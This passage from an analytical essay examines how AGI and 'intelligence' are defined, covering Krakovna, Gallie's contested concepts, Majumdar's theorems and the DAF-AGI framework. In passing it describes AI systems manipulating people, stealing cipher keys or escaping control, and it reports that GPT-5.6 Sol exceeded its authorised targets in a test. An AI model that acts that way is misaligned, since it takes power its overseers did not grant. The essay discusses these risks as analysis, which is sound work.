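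A speed-up of 1.7 would mean that 17 months' worth of progress took ten months, which wouldn't by itself be an explosion. For an explosion, each improvement in AI has to increase the speed-up by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. The most useful evidence would be repeated measurements at one company, made the same way each time, showing whether the speed-up grows from one model to the next.

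### "Capabilities" in place of "intelligence"

Krakovna proposes saying "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence" in discussions of catastrophic risk. "Superintelligence" would become "superhuman capabilities". Krakovna wouldn't drop the word "intelligence" everywhere, since some researchers do want to know whether AI has real understanding.

One reason for the change is that many people associate intelligence with consciousness or human emotions, neither of which the risk argument requires. Others associate it with IQ and the harmful ideologies built around it. The word also makes people think of mathematical ability more readily than political skill, although skill at manipulating people may be more dangerous. Critics can always say that an impressive AI system isn't *really* intelligent, but a system that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous whether or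 not it counts as intelligent.

Krakovna restates the risk argument as two claims: the world is on track to develop generally capable AI within a few decades, and such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower people. This removes several distractions and makes the claims easier to test. For example, someone who doubts that AI can manipulate people can ask for an experiment.

A drawback of the word "capabilities" is that it can suggest developers choose each one separately. One reader of the proposal expected people to ask why anyone would build AI that is good at deception, when it would be safer not to. But developers may not be able to leave deception out. A system that learns to play chess well may learn to set traps for its opponent, even if nobody asked for that. Another reader preferred several phrases, including "cognitive ability", partly because they make it clearer why different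 skills often come together.

A list of capabilities can also omit the ability to learn skills that aren't on it. This omission matters most for systems that learn efficiently, and evaluators can partly fix it by adding speed of learning to the list.

Krakovna's proposal doesn't fully solve the old problem, because someone must still decide which capabilities count towards being "generally capable" and how many are enough. One of the definitions Krakovna cites for general capability is Legg and Hutter's, which they wrote as a definition of intelligence. The proposal changes the term's connotations much more than the concept, though that can be enough to improve a public debate.

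### Pebblebed's case for "hardness"

Pebblebed's essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* rejects both the word "intelligence" and the arguments for AI risk. It argues that the word expresses only intuitions about what is smart and has no technical concept behind it that would let anyone prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits. It concludes that fears of AI ending humanity are too hard to falsify to justify extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of computing research.

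Legg and Hutter gave intelligence a precise mathematical definition, and Leike and Hutter proved theorems about it, so the essay is wrong that no such concept exists. But those theorems show that the intelligence scores it assigns depend heavily on an arbitrary choice, so the essay is right that mathematics can't yet support confident predictions about superintelligence. The objection has less force against the restated arguments, because companies can measure whether AI speeds up their research, and evaluators can test whether it plans well, without proving theorems about intelligence.

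Pebblebed would base the discussion on computational *hardness* instead. A problem is hard in this sense if there are strong reasons to believe that no program can solve every large case efficiently. One example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a long list. Most experts believe no efficient method exists, but nobody has proved it. The essay suggests using hard problems to confine AI, just as a cipher stops anyone without the key from reading a message.

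Hard problems limit what AI can do, but an AI system can often avoid having to solve them. A delivery company that can't find the shortest route can usually find one that is nearly as short. A system that can't break a cipher might steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. Mathematicians also haven't proved that the problems behind today's ciphers are hard, so a better method could still break one. Most importantly, people face the same limits as machines, so to escape control an AI system only has to do better than the people trying to stop it.

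## The case for and against fixing a definition

Krakovna and Pebblebed want to avoid the trouble with "intelligence" by using other words. The alternative is to keep a disputed term such as "AGI" and give it a fixed definition.

A claim that AGI has arrived can be tested only if some possible result would contradict it. Huang announced AGI without defining it, so no test could have shown that he was mistaken. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, complains that the lack of a shared definition prevents falsifiable claims and encourages people to change the standard for AGI. A sceptic can raise the standard whenever a model meets it, and a company can lower it to whatever its latest model does. A published definition lets others see these changes, although it doesn't prevent them.

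A definition can also help opponents find out where they disagree. The "AI 2027" forecasters expect AI to transform the world within a decade or so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, call AI a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, as electricity's did. The two groups' joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. The groups then agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, that it would not be one if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, and that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

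The forecasters have since moved away from the last point. The milestone in their November 2026 forecast, top-expert-dominating AI, isn't identical to strong AGI, but it is close enough to show the change. Readers couldn't have seen this change if both sides had only said "AGI".

Governments need a definition for the more practical reason that officials have to apply laws to particular companies. Suppose a law required an outside audit of any AGI but didn't define the term. A company could tell investors that it had built AGI and tell regulators that it hadn't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that definitions based on economic work allow both claims. A more precise definition would make it much harder to claim both.

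### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of repair *explication*, which he described as turning a "more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum.

A good replacement should resemble the old concept, be exact, and be fruitful, meaning that it helps people discover or do more than the old one. It should also be simple, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity matters only once the replacement meets the other requirements. Carnap's example was "fish", a word people once used for almost anything that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, and the change was worthwhile because the remaining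 animals have much more in common.

On this view, a definition of AGI should be judged by how well it serves a purpose, and it doesn't have to capture what AGI "really" means. The profit test in OpenAI and Microsoft's contract was simple and fairly exact, but it didn't resemble anyone's idea of general intelligence. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd similarly thinks the point of definitions is to identify important concepts. One definition he considers requires that employers prefer AI to a person for almost any job, and early 2026 models clearly didn't meet it.

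*Definitional alignment* applies Carnap's idea to AGI. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness. A definition used to trigger safety measures should err toward early alarms, but one used to judge public claims of success should not. A single official definition would therefore serve some of these purposes badly.

### The six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to making AGI the whole field's guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

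| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they share a goal | News stories and advertising repeat claims about AGI without asking what the speaker means by it |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make results hard to test | Researchers presented a model's ability to link objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
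| Presuming value-neutrality | A technical definition hides a choice about what matters | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck decides the goal | Researchers chase top benchmark scores, which bring rewards but are a poor guide to performance in real use |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's generality and put off deciding what it is for | Engineers can't easily test a "universal" system under standard operating conditions |
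| Normalised exclusion | Affected people and experts from other fields have little say | Image recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted for more than eight years |

"Generality debt" is a play on "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause extra work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can take in, and success on data it did not see in training. One laboratory could add image input, another could improve results on unfamiliar problems, and both could announce progress towards generality without explaining why their kind of generality was worth having.

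The examples show that the traps exist. They are weaker evidence that talk of AGI makes them worse, because most of the traps also occur in research that has nothing to do with AGI. Image recognition researchers, for instance, chased benchmark scores long before many of them spoke of AGI. Comparing projects that aim at AGI with similar ones that don't would provide better evidence, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't do this.

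They recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals in many ways, and let more people help choose those goals, including users, people affected by the results and the workers who label data. The history of deep learning supports trying many approaches. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry bet on expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, but it later produced today's AI. Spreading computing resources more evenly would make such long neglect of a promising idea less likely.

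Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that better definitions could avoid the traps while keeping AGI as the goal. They credit Morris and colleagues' levels with bringing disagreements into the open, and concede that they can't rule out a definition succeeding. But they think people want AGI as a goal largely because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that the words "intelligence" and "general" carry so much cultural weight that even a careful definition will add to the hype. If the field must have an overall goal, they would prefer that it be to support and benefit human beings.

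This is a good argument against using AGI to guide the whole field, but not against defining it. An evaluator can use DeepMind's levels to describe a system without thinking that everyone should try to build a level 5. The demand for specific goals even favours definitions, since "outperform 90th-percentile professionals at these tasks at this price" is far more specific than "build AGI". Their alternative goal is at least as vague as AGI. They reply that researchers have established ways of checking whether a technology meets the needs of particular groups, such as patients, but those researchers would still have to decide whose needs come first.

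### Whom the term serves

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make the more political argument that the term's vagueness suits its promoters, who can use it to attract private and public money and avoid accountability. One of their examples is former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's suggestion that AI's climate emissions needn't worry us because AGI would solve climate change. They also think that promises of AGI helped motivate a provision to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years, which the House of Representatives passed but the Senate later removed. They advise asking which social or political problems a person who talks about AGI wants to hide.

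If vagueness protects the promoters of AGI, a precise definition should weaken that protection. A promoter who had to specify which system would cut emissions, by how much and by when could no longer use AGI to excuse pollution today. Hanna and Bender's examples therefore support fixing a definition as strongly as they support abandoning the term.

Many company leaders have distanced themselves from the term AGI, which is surprising if it mainly serves their interests. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has "always disliked" the term and that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, called it marketing "hypnosis". Their criticism doesn't rule out self-interest, because a company that has raised money by promising AGI may also gain by dropping the word before anyone holds it to the promise. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya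 Nadella, doubted that AGI as defined in the contract with OpenAI would come soon, at a time when Microsoft stood to lose if AGI was declared.

Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words from other words. That fairly describes how developers begin to train them, but not what models such as GPT-6 Astra can do.

### A milestone or a region

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) that a declaration of AGI, under any definition, would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which undeniably worked and had immediate effects on the war and world politics. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects to be gradual, because no single level of ability is special and general-purpose technologies take decades to spread through an economy.

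They also find a fault in each kind of definition:

- *Effects on the world.* OpenAI's charter describes the state of the economy as much as an AI system. An AI system can't do the whole job of a medical researcher, for example, unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients. As with transformative AI, the effects become clear only afterwards.
- *Internal workings.* Researchers can't reliably observe whether a system understands or reasons as people do, and systems keep passing tests meant to show this without having the expected inner workings.
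- *Behaviour in tests.* Developers can build systems that beat the tests without being useful.

In their essay's argument about risk, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on the access people give it. They conclude that people can keep even a very capable system under control by withholding power and insisting on oversight.

The claim that declaring AGI would have no consequences was too strong when it was made. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft attached valuable rights to the word "AGI" until April 2026, and a government could do the same. But such consequences come from what people have agreed, so they don't show that AGI would be a turning point in the technology.

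The joint essay has a better reply, in which Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed within a decade. A demanding enough definition would therefore identify something that matters. They don't think this undermines their view, because they expect strong AGI to require a long period of learning from the real world, which would limit how fast it could arrive. The forecasters disagree with them, and no definition can settle which side is right.

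The distinction between capability and power is useful, but a system may take more power than people meant to give it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it went beyond its authorised targets in OpenAI's test. How well people can withhold power therefore depends partly on a system's capabilities and propensities.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers the complaint about vagueness by comparing AGI to a region someone is driving towards. The driver doesn't need to know exactly where the region begins, and its borders blur only as the driver gets near. Uncertainty about the border doesn't show that the region is imaginary or that the driver isn't getting closer. In the same way, people could sensibly discuss the approach of AGI for years before they needed to agree on a threshold.

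The comparison also suggests when the term will stop being useful. In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and thinks AI is now inside it. Some definitions have already been met and others are far off, so the word no longer gives all listeners the same idea of where AI is heading. Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters and explaining why it does. For example, fully automated AI research might start an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as people might cause permanent mass unemployment, and AI that can supply its own energy and chips might be able to do without people.

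Toner's milestones are also attempts at explication, and each needs more work before anyone could test for it. For instance, someone would have to decide whether AI research is "fully automated" if a person still approves the budget. But these questions are much narrower than the question of what counts as AGI. Toner also thinks that the term "superintelligence" can still serve the purpose that "AGI" once did, because superintelligence is far enough away. The term may not stay useful in this way, given that US agencies must now call all AI "Super Intelligence".

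### Whether AGI is essentially contested

The search for an agreed definition might fail because of the kind of concept being defined. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, identified a group of concepts about which people disagree endlessly without being confused. Democracy is a standard example. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, explains that in Gallie's view the dispute is part of the concept itself, so sharper definitions and better data won't end it. But Gallie set conditions for counting a concept as essentially contested, and many disputed concepts don't meet them.

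Gallie's first two conditions, as Pennanen quotes them, are that the concept credits someone with "some kind of valued achievement" and that the achievement is complex, though people value it as a whole. AGI fits fairly well. Most people, including many who hope it is never built, would regard building it as a great technical achievement. AGI combines range, skill, learning and independence, and people rank these differently, which is another of Gallie's conditions. The concept must also be open to revision as circumstances change, as AGI plainly is, and the rivals must recognise that others dispute their use of it. Morris and colleagues recognised this when they compared nine definitions before proposing their own, but Huang gave no sign of doing so.

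AGI least fits Gallie's condition that all rival users of a concept derive their use from an "original exemplar" whose authority they accept. Christian churches, for example, can disagree about what Christianity requires while all claiming to follow the example of Jesus. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats this condition as the key to Gallie's theory, though other interpreters play it down. No AGI existed when Gubrud and Legg coined the term. The human mind is the best candidate for an exemplar, and Chollet refers to it, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. But Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general, and a definition based on profit doesn't derive from the human mind.

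Gallie's last condition is that competition between rival uses of a concept sustains or improves the original exemplar's achievement. Competition over the definition of AGI has produced better tests, but without an agreed exemplar it is hard to say what those tests improve on.

AGI therefore meets several of Gallie's conditions but probably not all. *Definitional alignment* leaves the question open and relies only on the weaker prediction that further evidence about what AI can do won't by itself end the disagreement. This prediction seems right, partly because some of the disagreement is about how to use a word. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could end much of their dispute by using one word for a wide range of abilities and another for efficient learning. People who argue about democracy can't do this so easily, because each side thinks the other is wrong about the same ideal. To the extent that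 people argue about AGI because they want the word's prestige, they are closer to Gallie's case.

Even an essentially contested concept can have precise rules attached to it. An election law determines who has won without settling what democracy is. A law or contract could similarly define AGI for its own purposes while people continue to argue about what counts as AGI.

### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

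Majumdar's January 2026 paper asks whether AGI can have an exact definition that doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. It treats AGI as a relation between an AI agent and four things that somebody has to specify: a family of tasks, a probability distribution that sets how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. The agent must then meet nine conditions, including learning within a task, transferring skills between tasks and judging correctly how likely it is to succeed. The condition for breadth is:

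P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task drawn at random from the distribution

Here θ (theta) is the pass mark and δ (delta) is the allowed failure rate. If δ is 5%, the agent must reach the pass mark at least 95% of the time.

The first result is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. A model that is excellent at office work but very bad at planning repairs will pass if repairs come up once in a thousand tasks and fail if they come up once in ten. Leike and Hutter had found a similar dependence in Legg and Hutter's score. Majumdar concludes that claims and forecasts of AGI are undefined unless they specify the tasks. It is reasonable to require this of a law or a scientific claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition largely meets this requirement by specifying occupations, a share of tasks, a comparison group and a price limit.

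Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make an agent lose its status. The proof doesn't establish this, because it requires moving more than δ, the failure rate the standard allows, of the probability onto a task the agent fails. Suppose the standard allows 5% failures and the agent fails 2% of the time. Moving 1% of the probability onto a failed task raises the failure rate to about 3%, and the agent still passes. Moving 6% would make it fail, but that is more than the 5% the standard allows. A related proof about robustness works only if the standard allows no failures at all.

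The paper's most striking theorem, on certification, states that no computer program can correctly decide for every agent, by reading its code, whether that agent is an AGI, even when the tasks and everything else are specified. Majumdar derives this from Rice's theorem, an extension of Turing's result about programs that never stop. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide for every other program whether its behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

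Rice's theorem, however, is about programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory. If the list of tasks is also finite, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on all of them and calculate the answer. The theorem therefore probably does not apply to these agents.

Evaluators can test a particular system without a method that is right about every possible agent, just as programmers can often prove that a particular program will stop, although no method works for all programs. Evaluators don't need certainty either. Suppose they draw 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed distribution and a system passes 970. Its true success rate is then very likely between about 96% and 98%, which is good evidence that it meets a 95% standard.

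Another theorem in the paper supports this kind of testing. If an agent has adapted to a sample of n tasks, the expected gap between its performance on the sample and its true performance is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information about the sample the agent has absorbed. This limit shrinks as the sample grows, unless the agent has absorbed a great deal. A model that has memorised the questions has a high I, so its score guarantees little about its true performance, which is another reason to keep test questions private. Evaluators would also have to test again whenever the mix of tasks changed.

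Majumdar also concludes that self-improving AI can't rely on certifying itself or its successor as AGI. But an AI system that designs a successor only has to check whether the successor is better at designing AI, so the theorem doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion that proceeds in this way.

### Who writes, certifies and revises it

If a definition has to specify the tasks, somebody has to choose them, and that person may profit from the result. *Definitional alignment*, published in June 2026, treats definitions of AGI as possible public standards. Its framework, DAF-AGI, rates how well independent evaluators could use a definition to settle a public claim that a system is AGI. The five criteria are whether the definition provides a test, requires breadth that a claimant can't adjust afterwards, clarifies the role of autonomy, specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and gives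 results that stay comparable over time.

| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
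| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences. It also doesn't require an AGI to be autonomous. A definition gets a high rating for autonomy if it clearly states that a system may wait for instructions, and a low one if it leaves the matter open.

A separate audit, which gives no ratings, records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. This turns Hanna and Bender's general suspicion into questions with checkable answers. Under the framework, an author's interest is a reason to doubt that a definition is fit to be a public standard, much as people would doubt a safety rule written by the company it regulates, but it isn't proof that the definition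 is wrong. A definition can do well on the ratings and still raise concerns in the audit. The ARC-AGI tests, for example, get two partial and three high ratings, but their authors keep substantial control over the tasks and any changes to them.

The audit also applies to companies' capability thresholds. Companies write and apply these themselves, though Anthropic publishes a log of changes. The expert panel in OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft would have provided stronger verification, but the public could not have read the whole contract or appealed a ruling.

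*Definitional alignment* raises particular concerns about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. It cites an index of nineteen Latin American countries that together produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. Such countries needn't write their own definitions, but they should be able to examine an imported one, dispute it and refuse later changes. The paper calls this ability "definitional sovereignty", and it costs much less than building advanced AI. It may not achieve much on its own, though, since a company can ignore objections from a country whose market it doesn't need.

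The framework's main weakness is that one person, J. E. Aguilera Briones, devised the criteria, chose the definitions and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that this makes the result a plausibility argument, not a validation, and discloses that wider use of the framework would help his career. Some of the ratings are open to challenge. He pieced together the lowest-rated definition from common phrases, so its faults partly reflect his wording. The human ability profile gets a high rating for its test, although two people grading the same system by hand may reach different totals.

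*Definitional alignment* publishes its scoring rules and the reasons for each rating so that others can repeat the exercise. The best test would be to have people with opposed interests, such as a developer, a regulator and a critic of the term, rate the same definitions separately. If their ratings differed widely, the framework would only have shifted the dispute from AGI to the ratings, though each side's reasons would be in writing.
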